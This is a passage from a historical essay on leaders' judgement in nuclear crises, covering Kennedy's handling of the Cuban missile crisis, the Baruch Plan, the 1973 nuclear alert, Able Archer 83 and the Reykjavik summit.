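| Invasion | 90,000 to more than 150,000 men | The Soviet Union would probably respond elsewhere, perhaps in Berlin |

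Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, did the most to slow the discussion. He doubted that the missiles changed the military balance at all, though the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, thought they changed it substantially. He also said nobody had thought through what would happen after an attack, and he asked the State and Defense departments to write down the likely consequences of each option.

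Kennedy agreed that the Soviet Union could already destroy the United States without missiles in Cuba. He worried that if he did nothing after his public warnings, Khrushchev would press him harder elsewhere. But he could not understand why Khrushchev had taken the risk. He said it was as if the United States had put missiles in Turkey, which would be "goddamn dangerous". Bundy replied that it had done so. That morning, Kennedy's advisers had told him that about fifteen American Jupiter missiles were in Turkey.

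Over the next three days Kennedy came to favour a blockade. On 19 October he met the Joint Chiefs, who wanted a large air strike. Stern writes in *Capturing History as it Really Happened in October 1962* that Kennedy had come to tell them his decision, not to ask their opinion. Kennedy explained that an attack on Cuba would give the Soviet Union "a clear line to take Berlin". General Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force, called the blockade "almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich" (Naftali, Zelikow and May, 2001).

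The choice looks better given what historians now know. On 21 October General Walter Sweeney, who would have commanded the air strike, told Kennedy that it would destroy at most about 90% of the known missiles. The Badger Herald (2002) reported from newly released documents that American officials had located only 33 of the 42 medium-range missiles in Cuba by the end of the crisis. A strike on those 33 would have left about three of them, plus the nine that nobody had found. The New York Review of Books gives the number meant for use as 36, so some of those twelve may have been training missiles. Even so, a successful strike could have left several working missiles with crews who had just been attacked.

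Kennedy announced the blockade on 22 October. It let him apply pressure without killing anyone and left Khrushchev time to respond. Soviet ships carrying more missiles turned back, but crews in Cuba kept working on the missiles that had already arrived.

### 27 October in the White House

On the evening of 26 October Khrushchev sent Kennedy a long private letter suggesting that he would remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next morning Moscow broadcast a second letter, which also demanded the removal of the Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Bundy transcribed the tapes of that day's meetings himself, and *October 27, 1962* (Bundy and Blight 1987) is a shortened version of his transcript.

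Kennedy thought most of the world would see the second offer as "a very fair trade". The Jupiters had little military value, and he had tried to remove them the year before. Nearly all his advisers objected. Paul Nitze, an assistant defence secretary, passed on a warning that the Turks would find the idea "absolutely anathema". Bundy said that the NATO allies would conclude that America was selling out their defence for its own. He added that everyone in the government who dealt with the alliance agreed.

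Kennedy kept asking what would happen if he refused the Soviet offer. Within days he might have to bomb or invade Cuba, the Soviet Union might seize West Berlin in return, and America's allies would then wish he had accepted. He reminded his advisers "how quickly everybody's courage goes when the blood starts to flow". According to bargaining theory, a leader should compare an offer with what is likely to happen if he refuses it. Kennedy did so, while many of his advisers compared it with the better terms of the night before.

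Kennedy was less sure of what Khrushchev would accept. He argued that Khrushchev could not retreat from a public demand. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, told him he was wrong and that Khrushchev mainly needed to be able to say he had saved Cuba from invasion. Kennedy remained doubtful but agreed to try Thompson's approach. His reply to Khrushchev accepted the terms of the first letter and did not mention the Jupiter missiles.

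Bundy and Blight point out that nobody in the room was eager to attack Cuba, and that Kennedy and his advisers mostly disagreed about whether world opinion or NATO mattered more. Bundy was defending his own conduct as well as Kennedy's, but the transcript supports his account. The push for war came from the Joint Chiefs, who that afternoon recommended a massive air strike by Monday 29 October, with an invasion to follow.

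Then a missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. Soviet generals in Cuba had given the order without permission from Moscow, but Kennedy's advisers assumed that Moscow had ordered the attack. U. Alexis Johnson, a senior State Department official, said that undisciplined Cuban gunners might fire by mistake but that when a Russian crew fired, it was "not any accident". McCone took the attack to mean that Khrushchev had given a new order. In the transcript, only Vice President Lyndon Johnson came close to the truth, worrying that "some crazy Russian captain" might pull a trigger.

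McNamara wanted to bomb the missile battery at dawn. Kennedy at first seemed to agree, but he later decided to wait, and the reprisal never took place. While Kennedy was out of the room, McNamara described how an attack on Cuba might grow into a larger war:

1. The United States would have to attack with hundreds of sorties, which would almost certainly lead to an invasion.
2. The Soviet Union would probably respond by attacking the Jupiters in Turkey.
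3. NATO would have to reply, at the very least by bombing Soviet warships or naval bases on the Black Sea.

He called this last step "damned dangerous" and proposed disarming the Jupiters before any attack on Cuba, to give the Soviet Union less reason to strike Turkey. Johnson and George Ball, the under secretary of state, saw at once that if the United States was willing to give up the Jupiters anyway, it might as well trade them and avoid the war.

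Another U-2 had strayed into Soviet airspace that day because of a navigation error. Kennedy remarked that there was "always some SOB who doesn't get the word". *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (Blanton, 2022) quotes this remark in an account of how human errors that day could have started a war by accident.

### The submarine B-59

Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev knew of what may have been the most dangerous incident of the day. Four Soviet submarines had sailed for Cuba on 1 October, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. The American crews hunting them did not know about these torpedoes and dropped small practice depth charges as a signal to surface, a procedure Kennedy and McNamara had discussed a few days earlier.

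On the night of 27 October one of the submarines, B-59, surfaced because its batteries were exhausted. Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, was aboard. In a 1997 talk, translated by the National Security Archive (2022), he described aircraft passing 20 to 30 metres overhead, searchlights, and bursts of cannon fire around the boat. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, was blinded and could not tell what was happening.

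The most detailed account of what followed comes from Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines. Ketov said Savitsky believed war had begun, ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. But a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below quickly. Arkhipov, still on the tower, realised the Americans were signalling and not attacking, and calmed him down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

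In 2002 Thomas Blanton, the director of the National Security Archive, said that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", as the Lawrence Journal-World reported. The evidence for this is weaker than he made it sound. Three members of B-59's crew also said that Savitsky had called for the torpedo, but none of them saw the exchange on the tower, and Ketov was on a different boat. Arkhipov said nothing about his own role and used the word "nuclear" only when quoting a headline. The commanders' report of December 1962 left out the incident, though they had good reason to hide it. The accounts agree that a frightened captain nearly mistook a signal for an attack, but they do not show how close he came to firing.

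### The secret trade

That evening Robert Kennedy met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and told him that the United States would remove the Jupiters from Turkey within a few months, but only if the Soviet Union kept the arrangement secret. President Kennedy had told only a few members of ExComm about the offer. On 28 October Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba in return for President Kennedy's public promise not to invade.

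Kennedy also had a plan in case the Soviets rejected his private offer. Dean Rusk, his secretary of state, revealed in 1987 that Kennedy had arranged for the United Nations to propose a public trade of the missiles. Kennedy never needed the plan, so nobody can be sure he would have used it, but it suggests he was prepared to accept a humiliating compromise rather than attack.

Kennedy may have offered more than he needed to when he agreed to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey. The historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who worked from Soviet leadership records, found that Khrushchev was already telling his colleagues to retreat when Dobrynin's report of the offer arrived. Thompson had apparently read Khrushchev better than Kennedy had. But Kennedy could not have known what Khrushchev was about to do, and the Jupiters were a small concession for better odds of a peaceful settlement.

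Castro learned of the settlement from the radio. On the night of 26 October he had written to Khrushchev that he expected an American attack within days, and had urged him to use nuclear weapons first if the Americans invaded. Castro hoped to keep the smaller nuclear weapons Khrushchev had sent, which the Americans had not discovered. On 22 November Anastas Mikoyan, Khrushchev's deputy, told the Cuban leaders in a four-hour conversation that these had to leave too (National Security Archive, 2012). The last warheads left on 1 December, more than a month after the settlement.

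### What the leaders did not know

Much of what the leaders believed was wrong or incomplete:

| Leader | What he believed or did not know | What historians have learned |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy | Had no firm evidence of nuclear warheads in Cuba | The first warheads had arrived on 4 October |
| Kennedy | Did not know of tactical nuclear warheads, meant for battlefield use | About 100 were there |
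| Kennedy | Intelligence put Soviet troops in Cuba at about 10,000 | There were about 42,000 |
| Kennedy | His advisers thought Moscow had ordered the attack on the U-2 | Generals in Cuba acted on their own |
| Khrushchev | Thought palm trees would hide the missiles | His own officers had found that they would not |
| Khrushchev | Did not know how much Kennedy would concede | Kennedy was arguing for the trade against his advisers |
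| Both | Did not know what was happening aboard B-59 | Its captain may have called for a nuclear torpedo |

The tactical weapons mattered most. American intelligence never detected any of the warheads while they were in Cuba, according to the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022). Under the full American war plan, a quarter of a million men would have faced Soviet troops armed with nuclear rockets and cruise missiles. These weapons could have destroyed the landing force on the beaches or the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay. If the Soviets had used them, Kennedy would have faced enormous pressure to reply with nuclear weapons.

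Soviet commanders might not have used their nuclear weapons against an invasion. Nikolai Beloborodov, the officer in charge of the warheads, said that using them would have been "the beginning of the end". Moscow had also ordered its forces in Cuba on 22 and 27 October not to use nuclear weapons without its permission. But the generals who shot down the U-2 had not waited for permission. An invasion would have given them far stronger reasons to act and might have cut their communications with Moscow. The Joint Chiefs recommended an invasion without knowing of this risk.

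### The case for skill

Some historians credit both leaders with ending the crisis. Kennedy first planned to bomb Cuba but changed the plan within three days. He overruled the Joint Chiefs, held back after the U-2 was lost and looked for terms that Khrushchev could accept. Khrushchev stopped his ships, kept Moscow in control of the nuclear weapons and gave up the missiles when he saw where the crisis was heading. His son Sergei, in American Heritage's *The Cuban Missile Crisis as seen from the Kremlin*, dismisses as mythology the American story that his father simply "blinked" when Kennedy stood firm.

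The tapes show Kennedy doing most of the things that make up good judgement, though not all from the start. He revised his view, listened when Thompson flatly contradicted him, and thought about how refusing Khrushchev's proposed missile trade would look after a war had begun. On 16 October he did not see the resemblance between Soviet missiles in Cuba and American missiles in Turkey, but by 27 October he understood it better than anyone else in the room.

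Kennedy also needed time. The Americans had discovered the missiles in secret, so he could think for six days before the public knew. McNamara had expected the news to leak within about a week. If a newspaper had published it on 16 October, Kennedy would have had to respond while he and most of his advisers still favoured an air strike. In a faster crisis, a president with the same abilities might not have time to use them.

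### The case for luck

Other historians think the leaders deserve little credit for escaping a danger they had created. A prominent example is Serhii Plokhy, who used Ukrainian and KGB archives for his book *Nuclear Folly*. The American Scholar's review, *Seconds from Midnight*, describes the book as an attack on the myth that skilled diplomacy saved the world. Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis* notes that the follies in Plokhy's account come from the two governments' failure to understand each other. Radchenko and Zubok likewise conclude that the difference between catastrophe and peace often comes down to "pure chance".

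Both leaders helped create the danger. Khrushchev relied on a foolish report when he sent the missiles, and the National Security Archive (2012) calls the decision to put nuclear torpedoes on the submarines reckless. Kennedy's government had spent a year giving Castro reasons to fear an invasion. Even on the evening of 16 October, Bundy asked Kennedy to approve more sabotage in Cuba. Kennedy decided against laying mines for the moment but did not object to the rest. At the same meeting, his brother wondered whether they could stage an incident to justify an attack, or "sink the *Maine* again or something", a reference to the American warship whose loss helped start a war with Spain in 1898.

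Kennedy's own estimate of the risk also counts against him. His aide Theodore Sorensen reported in the biography *Kennedy* (1965) that the president put the chance of war at between one in three and even. On the scale used earlier for brinkmanship, where winning is worth 100 and conceding 0, a leader should accept a one-in-three risk of war only if war is less bad than −200. For an even chance, the limit is −100. A nuclear war would have been far worse than either limit.

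There are two ways to defend Kennedy. He may have been thinking of any war with the Soviet Union, including a conventional one, and he did not believe that giving way was safe, since he expected Khrushchev to move against Berlin next. Nobody can check whether his estimate of the odds of war was well calibrated, because the crisis happened only once. But if he believed it, the blockade was a much bigger gamble than its reputation as the moderate option suggests, and his willingness to trade the Jupiter missiles on 27 October, when the risk seemed to be rising, is easier to justify.

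The record of subordinates in the crisis is more mixed than Arkhipov's story suggests. Arkhipov may have prevented a disaster, and Soviet officers kept the warheads in Cuba under control. But subordinates also shot down one U-2, flew another into Soviet airspace and failed to tell Khrushchev that Cuba's palm trees would not hide the missiles. Neither leader could control thousands of armed people from thousands of miles away, and any one of those people could have made a fatal mistake on each day the crisis continued. According to the National Security Archive (2024), McNamara came to doubt that anyone could manage such a crisis.

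The two explanations are therefore compatible. Kennedy and Khrushchev reduced the danger from their own decisions by slowing events down, and the danger from other people's decisions by ending the crisis on 28 October. But they had already exposed the world to accidents that skilled bargaining could not prevent. A leader with better judgement would have been less likely to start the crisis, but once it had begun, might have had no better odds of surviving 27 October.

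### What others might have done

Several people with a real chance of holding power recommended more dangerous action than Kennedy took. On 16 October, Dillon, the treasury secretary, and Lyndon Johnson, who became president thirteen months later, both favoured a quick strike. When Kennedy told congressional leaders about the blockade on 22 October, Senators Richard Russell and William Fulbright argued for an invasion. Castro wanted Khrushchev to answer an invasion with a nuclear attack. Others were more cautious. Adlai Stevenson, who had twice been the Democratic candidate for president, asked Kennedy on the first day not to order an air strike until he had explored a peaceful solution. On the Soviet side, Mikoyan had doubts about sending the missiles at all.

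However, early advice is a poor guide to what these people would have done in office. Kennedy also wanted an air strike on 16 October. Johnson said that day that he would "take it out", but by 27 October he was asking why the United States did not simply trade the Jupiter missiles and save the lives that would be lost in an invasion. If he had been president, he might have changed his mind in time, as Kennedy did, or he might already have ordered the strike.

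Kennedy told few people about the secret trade, and Johnson was not one of them. Like most Americans, Johnson believed that Khrushchev had given way to a firm threat, so he became president believing a misleading account of how Kennedy had avoided a war.

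## Three more tests of leaders from the nuclear age: 1946, 1973 and 1983–86

The Cuban crisis may not be typical, and three other episodes tested different leaders at different tasks. In 1946 Harry Truman and Joseph Stalin had a chance to put atomic energy under international control before an arms race began. In October 1973 American officials put their nuclear forces on alert while President Richard Nixon was apparently asleep. In 1983, when Ronald Reagan was president, a military exercise alarmed Moscow, but by 1986 he and Mikhail Gorbachev were talking at a summit about abolishing nuclear weapons. The questions for each episode are what the leaders knew, what better bargain they could have had and what decided the outcome.

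### The Baruch Plan

The American plan for international control began with a forecast by Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American wartime science. In September 1944 they predicted that the American and British lead in atomic weapons would last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. They thought that after that, only international agreements against secret research and surprise attack could make anyone safe. Their forecast was nearly right, as the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, expected the Soviet Union to need up to twenty years. Truman therefore had conflicting forecasts from people who seemed equally qualified to make them.

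In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, a public administrator, published a plan that was largely the work of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. It proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself. This would make inspection easier, because a reactor for electricity and a reactor for bombs look much alike. If only the authority could lawfully run such plants, inspectors would not have to guess what a national plant was for, since any such plant would be a violation.

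Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch kept most of the scheme and added punishments. His speech of 14 June 1946, which is in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), set these terms:

- Inspectors would have free access to every country, mainly to look for hidden mines and plants.
- Countries would agree in advance on penalties for such acts as making a bomb or seizing one of the authority's plants.
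- No permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator.
- The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock, but only once the system of control was working.

Baruch defended the veto clause by arguing that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, which left no time for debate. Time magazine reported that delegates privately called the clause "unrealistic". Acheson had also opposed it. Whatever the voting rules, punishing a great power would in practice mean going to war with it, and other countries would take a violation as a warning to start arming. The clause therefore added little to anyone's security. It also required Stalin to give up his one protection in an organisation where America's friends held most of the votes.

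Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones before discussing control. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the United States to give up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Each proposal left one side relying on a promise that the other might later have no reason to keep. In July the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll, and Truman told Baruch that the country should not throw away its gun until it was sure that nobody else could arm.

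The Soviet position shifted that autumn. On 12 October Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned Moscow that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose all verification. On 7 November Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, asked Stalin to let him propose permanent international inspection, and Stalin agreed two days later. But the inspectors would have worked within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. David Holloway, who describes these cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, warns against taking them as proof that Stalin wanted an agreement. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and he also wanted to stop the United States from gaining politically from its monopoly. A reasonable-sounding alternative to Baruch's plan served that purpose even if nobody accepted it.

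On 30 December the UN commission endorsed the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

Scholars disagree about whether better bargaining could have saved the Baruch Plan. In the works Hatz reviews, Zaidi and Dafoe blame secrecy, American domestic politics, sovereignty and the worsening Cold War, while Boudreaux and colleagues think Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Skilled negotiators could have eased several of these obstacles. But Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up building a bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. Hindsight may have coloured Gromyko's memory, but the Soviet crash programme, which was under way ten months before Baruch spoke, supports his account.

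Most likely, no settlement existed that both men would have accepted and kept. The veto clause was still an error of judgement. The United States would have given up almost nothing by dropping it, and would have learned whether Stalin objected to the clause or to international control itself. Boudreaux and colleagues point out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which did limit the spread of nuclear weapons, came only after each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from keeping the weapons from other countries.

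### The alert of October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. Two weeks later Israel was winning, and Henry Kissinger, both secretary of state and national security adviser, agreed a ceasefire with the Soviet leadership in Moscow. It was to start on 22 October. Israel went on fighting and surrounded Egypt's Third Army of about 20,000 men.

Kissinger had helped to bring this about. According to *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld*, an official history from the US Department of Defense, he told the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, that she would hear no "violent protests from Washington" if something happened during the night while he was flying home. Citing a declassified Israeli cable, Quandt (2023) writes in *The October 1973 Arab-Israeli War* that on 23 October Kissinger assured the Israeli ambassador that the United States would not press Israel to return to the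 ceasefire lines, and remarked that he would lose his job if anyone knew how closely they were working together. Quandt served on the National Security Council staff during the war.

At 9:35 pm on 24 October the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, read Kissinger a letter from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. Brezhnev proposed that American and Soviet troops enforce the ceasefire together. If the United States refused, he wrote, the Soviet Union would have to consider "taking appropriate steps unilaterally". American intelligence had already seen seven Soviet airborne divisions go on alert. The Soviet airlift of weapons to the Arab states had also stopped, which might have freed the planes to carry soldiers.

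Seven officials met in the White House at about 10:40. None of them had been elected, and the country had no vice president, because Spiro Agnew had resigned and the Senate had not yet confirmed Gerald Ford. At 11:41 Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, sent American forces worldwide to DEFCON 3, their highest readiness for war with the Soviet Union since 1962. The group also moved aircraft carriers, recalled 75 B-52 bombers from Guam and alerted the 82nd Airborne Division.

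The participants later gave conflicting accounts of Nixon's role:

| Account | Nixon's part in the alert |
|---|---|
| Nixon, press conference, 26 October 1973 | He ordered it shortly after midnight |
| James Schlesinger, defence secretary, the same day | Nixon was "in complete command" all evening |
| Nixon's memoirs | He told his aides to plan a firm response and thought an alert might be needed |
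| Memoirs of Alexander Haig, his chief of staff | Nixon left the meeting to Haig and never specifically ordered an alert |
| Schlesinger, interview in 2007 | Haig came and went, reporting what Nixon had agreed to |

Transcripts of that night's telephone calls are better evidence than any of these. Kissinger asked Haig whether to wake the president, and Haig said no. Half an hour later Kissinger still had not spoken to Nixon, who he said "would just start charging around". The timing also contradicts Nixon's claim at the press conference, because Moorer had sent the order before midnight. The Nixon Foundation (2014) still credits Nixon with raising the alert, but the official historians conclude that neither Kissinger nor Schlesinger sought his permission. Haig may have spoken to Nixon without anyone recording it, but the officials did not know for certain that Nixon approved until the next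 morning.

Nixon was in a bad state that week. On 20 October he had forced out the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal, and Congress had begun to discuss impeachment. On the evening of the alert he telephoned Kissinger and said that his enemies wanted to kill him and that "I may physically die". People around him reportedly saw him drinking heavily. The historian Jussi Hanhimäki writes that Nixon had been drinking and could not have made informed decisions, while Robert Dallek wonders whether he had taken sedatives.

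Accounts of the alert often quote Kissinger's remark that the president "was loaded". The remark comes from the Office of the Historian's *Transcript of Telephone Conversation*, in which Kissinger declines a call from the British prime minister on Nixon's behalf. CBS News dates it to 11 October, thirteen days before the alert. It is good evidence that Kissinger thought Nixon unfit to take a call on one night of the war, but not evidence about the night of the alert.

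Ten days earlier, Nixon had shown the best judgement in his government. Kissinger wanted to resupply Israel discreetly with chartered airliners, but the plan had stalled because no airline would fly into a war zone. Nixon saw that the Arab states would blame the United States as much for three planes as for 300, and he ordered a full military airlift. The official historians credit him with a far better grasp of the problem than Kissinger had. A leader's judgement can evidently vary a great deal within a fortnight, which makes it hard to measure once and for all.

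The seven officials misread the Soviets. Kissinger believed that Moscow was exploiting Watergate ("they find a cripple facing impeachment") and that hard-liners had forced Brezhnev to act. In fact, Brezhnev had added the threat himself as a bluff. The Soviet Union had no serious plan to send troops, and its leaders barely understood Watergate.

They also gave Moscow a muddled signal. In Dobrynin (1973), *Record of a Conversation with A. Haig*, the ambassador complains that the White House rang him almost every hour to ask Moscow to wait for Nixon's reply, but never mentioned the alert. The reply did not mention it either. Dobrynin accused Washington of creating the crisis artificially. He had his own reasons to say so, and he said little about Brezhnev's threat, but his complaint about the signal is fair. For a threat to work, the opponent needs to know what to avoid doing, and Moscow had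 to work that out from military movements and radio reports.

Historians disagree about who showed restraint in Moscow. According to the Pentagon historians, some members of the Politburo, the Soviet ruling committee, wanted to mobilise and Brezhnev refused. "Let him cool down and explain the nuclear alert first," he said of Nixon. In Sergey Radchenko's less flattering account, *Stumbling Toward Armageddon*, Brezhnev had gone to a hunting lodge to recover from exhaustion but was up at night telephoning his office. He wrote the letter to Nixon there, along with a request to the Politburo for tougher measures, but somebody in the leadership quietly dropped the request. Both accounts may be true, since Radchenko describes the hours before the American alert and the Pentagon historians describe the hours after it. If so, both superpowers had an impaired leader on the same night, and other people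 made some of the decisions for each of them, softening the response in Moscow and possibly making it more dangerous in Washington.

On 25 October Brezhnev sent a conciliatory answer, recorded by Dobrynin, that mentioned observers and other joint measures but no troops. The United States pressed Israel to let food and water through to the Third Army, and the ceasefire held. Kissinger could have applied that pressure two days earlier, which would have removed Brezhnev's reason for the threat. Quandt thinks an even better chance came on 12–13 October. Meir had agreed to a ceasefire in place, but President Anwar Sadat of Egypt turned it down, and records do not yet show how close that ceasefire came to happening.

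James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in Bunk, calls the alert "probably the most dangerous moment" of the second half of the Cold War. Schlesinger told reporters at the time that the two countries had been "very far away from a confrontation", though he was trying to calm things down. The alert probably prevented nothing, because Brezhnev had not intended to send troops, though Kissinger believed it had worked. It did no harm mainly because Brezhnev chose to ignore it.

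### Able Archer

By the autumn of 1983 US–Soviet relations were worse than at any time since the 1960s. In September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner that strayed into Soviet airspace. From 7 to 11 November NATO held Able Archer, its yearly rehearsal of the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The World (2015) reported that in that year's exercise crews loaded warplanes with dummy weapons realistic enough to fool Soviet spies, and that the original script had parts for the defence secretary and the president. The Soviet air force put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert.

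How close this came to war is one of the main disputes about the late Cold War. In 1984 the CIA concluded that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts with access to secret files, concluded the opposite. It wrote that American actions might, without anyone intending it, have put relations with Moscow on "a hair trigger". Nate Jones, who led the National Security Archive's twelve-year effort to get the board's report released, argues that the Kremlin did fear an attack.

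Fritz Ermarth, who wrote the early CIA assessments, replies in The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare* that hindsight makes the agency easy to criticise and that talk of near-war goes much too far. The historian Simon Miles has argued from Warsaw Pact records that Soviet intelligence recognised Able Archer as an exercise. The board's evidence is hard to judge because censors blacked out much of its section on Able Archer, according to The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War*. The remaining text indicates that at least some Soviet leaders worried that the exercise was a cover for a real attack.

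A careful air force would ready some bombers whether it put the chance of attack at one in a hundred or one in three, so the alerted aircraft do not show how likely Moscow thought an attack was. The evidence for real anxiety in Moscow is stronger than the evidence for an imminent Soviet strike.

Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the senior intelligence officer of the US air forces in Europe, noticed the Soviet activity and advised against raising the American alert level in response. Reagan had no part in the decision. Perroots's advice mattered whichever side of the debate is right, because if he had advised raising the alert level, each country would have seen the other preparing.

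### What Reagan learned

Reagan's diary and memoirs suggest that the episode changed his mind about how much Soviet leaders feared the United States. On 18 November 1983 he wrote that they seemed so paranoid about being attacked that he ought to tell them nobody in America intended it. He later recalled his surprise at finding that many people at the top of the Soviet system were genuinely afraid of the United States. Robert McFarlane, his national security adviser, and other officials said this discovery pushed Reagan towards diplomacy. In the same weeks, according to The Week's *The Soviet War Scare of 1983*, Reagan had his first briefing on the nuclear war plans and heard that even a "winnable" war would kill at least 60 million people. He also watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. In January 1984 he gave a strikingly conciliatory speech about the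 Soviet Union.

Some historians, notably Beth Fischer, date a reversal in Reagan's policy to these months, but others doubt that there was one. He had already proposed eliminating both sides' intermediate-range missiles in 1981, and in March 1983 he had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for a missile shield that he hoped would make nuclear weapons obsolete. His secretary of state, George Shultz, had been arguing for talks since before Able Archer. Reagan also faced an election in 1984.

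Reagan had a horror of nuclear war before Able Archer. Afterwards, he also seems to have recognised that his own conduct could frighten Moscow into a war neither side wanted, which shows a better understanding of his opponent. Gorbachev's rise can't explain the change of tone, because he came to power fourteen months after the January speech. It may well explain why the change produced results, since the two Soviet leaders before him were ill and died in office.

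This is probably the best evidence from the nuclear age that a leader can learn on the job, but it isn't very reassuring. Reagan had been president for nearly three years before he grasped how he looked to Moscow, and he learned it from a scare. Brezhnev's caution in 1973 came partly from the memory of Khrushchev's gamble in Cuba, which was also a near miss. Leaders can also learn the wrong lesson. Kissinger concluded that the 1973 alert had been a success, much as Lyndon Johnson had concluded from the Cuban crisis that firmness worked.

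### Reykjavik

Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986, when their countries had more than 60,000 nuclear warheads between them. It was meant to be a short preparatory meeting, but Gorbachev arrived with sweeping proposals, and their advisers negotiated through the night. By morning the advisers had agreed to cut long-range forces to 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers on each side. The leaders then agreed to remove all intermediate-range missiles from Europe and limit each country to 100 warheads on such missiles elsewhere. On the last afternoon they discussed eliminating all nuclear weapons.

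| | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| First five years | Halve long-range nuclear weapons | The same |
| Next five years | Eliminate all ballistic missiles | Eliminate all remaining long-range nuclear weapons, including those on bombers |
| Missile defence | Stay in the 1972 treaty limiting it for ten years, but keep developing and testing SDI | Stay in the treaty for ten years and test space-based parts only in laboratories |

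Each side had made an offer that favoured itself, because the Soviet Union relied more on ballistic missiles and the United States more on bombers. Reagan set this difference aside by saying he would be happy to eliminate all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev said they could do that, and Shultz said, "Let's do it."

The deal then failed over the word "laboratories". Reagan had promised Americans a shield and believed the limit would kill it. He also wanted a shield as insurance against cheating once the missiles were gone, and he offered to share the technology. Gorbachev did not believe him and said that the United States would not even share its milking machines. His doubt was reasonable, since Reagan could not bind the presidents who would be in office when a shield was ready. Gorbachev feared that a country with a shield could strike first and survive the retaliation.

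Both men were bargaining over a missile defence that did not exist. SDI was many years from working at best, so confining it to the laboratory for ten years might have delayed it very little, and it was no great danger to the Soviet Union. Forty years later, no country has a shield that could stop a large nuclear attack. Better technical advice, or more trust in the advice they had, might have shown each leader that he could concede without losing much.

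At Reykjavik, Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing on a sentence about abolishing nuclear weapons, and people who regret the outcome call the summit the best chance of nuclear disarmament the world has had. Abolition itself would also have needed the consent of many people who were not there, and inspections that nobody had designed. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, was appalled that Reagan had come so close, because NATO relied on nuclear weapons to offset larger Soviet armies in Europe. The American Joint Chiefs had not studied what a world without ballistic missiles would require. Britain, France and China had their own nuclear weapons and took no part in the talks.

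Gorbachev had insisted that his proposals be accepted as a single package, so the dispute over SDI blocked the rest. In February 1987 he separated the intermediate-range missiles from the package, as the physicist Andrei Sakharov, newly released from internal exile, had urged. The resulting Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, signed that December, banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, including those that the Reykjavik terms would have allowed. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles under each other's inspection. The figures for long-range weapons worked out overnight at Reykjavik became the basis of another treaty in 1991.

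The two leaders had left Reykjavik visibly upset, and most newspapers reported a failure. But each had learned how much the other was prepared to give up, which bargainers usually have reason to hide. An observer who judged the summit by its immediate result would have called it a disaster.

### What a handful of cases can establish

Gavin concluded that officials almost always carry out what the president decides on questions of nuclear war. An exception came in 1973, when officials acted first and told the president in the morning.

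These cases are too few to show how often anything happens. Even if the crises of 1962, 1973 and 1983 had each carried a 63% risk of nuclear war, all three would have ended peacefully about one time in twenty, which is the usual threshold for rejecting a hypothesis.

Historians also pick cases that were dramatic and left good records. A leader who quietly settled a dispute before anyone went on alert leaves no famous crisis, so the skill that matters most may be the hardest to find. Quandt notes that American and Israeli archives on 1973 are far fuller than Arab or Soviet ones, so historians can find Kissinger's mistakes in his own words but have to reconstruct Sadat's.

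A leader's influence is even harder to separate from the effect of circumstances. Stalin would not let inspectors roam his country, and forty years later Gorbachev let them in. But the circumstances had changed too. Stalin had no bomb and wanted one, while Gorbachev had tens of thousands of warheads and an economy that could not easily pay for more. To separate these causes, a researcher would need to compare leaders who faced much the same situation and chose differently, but the famous cases of the nuclear age include hardly any such pairs.

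## Nuclear crises under leaders now in office

Historians can judge Kennedy and Nixon partly from tapes and transcripts, but they have almost no such records for the leaders who control nuclear weapons today. They know these leaders' crises mainly from speeches, leaks and news reports. *World nuclear forces*, by the Swedish research institute SIPRI, estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states had about 12,187 nuclear weapons at the start of 2026 and kept 2,100 to 2,200 of them on high alert.

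### Who leads the nine states

| State | Leader, early December 2026 | In office since | Earlier periods in power |
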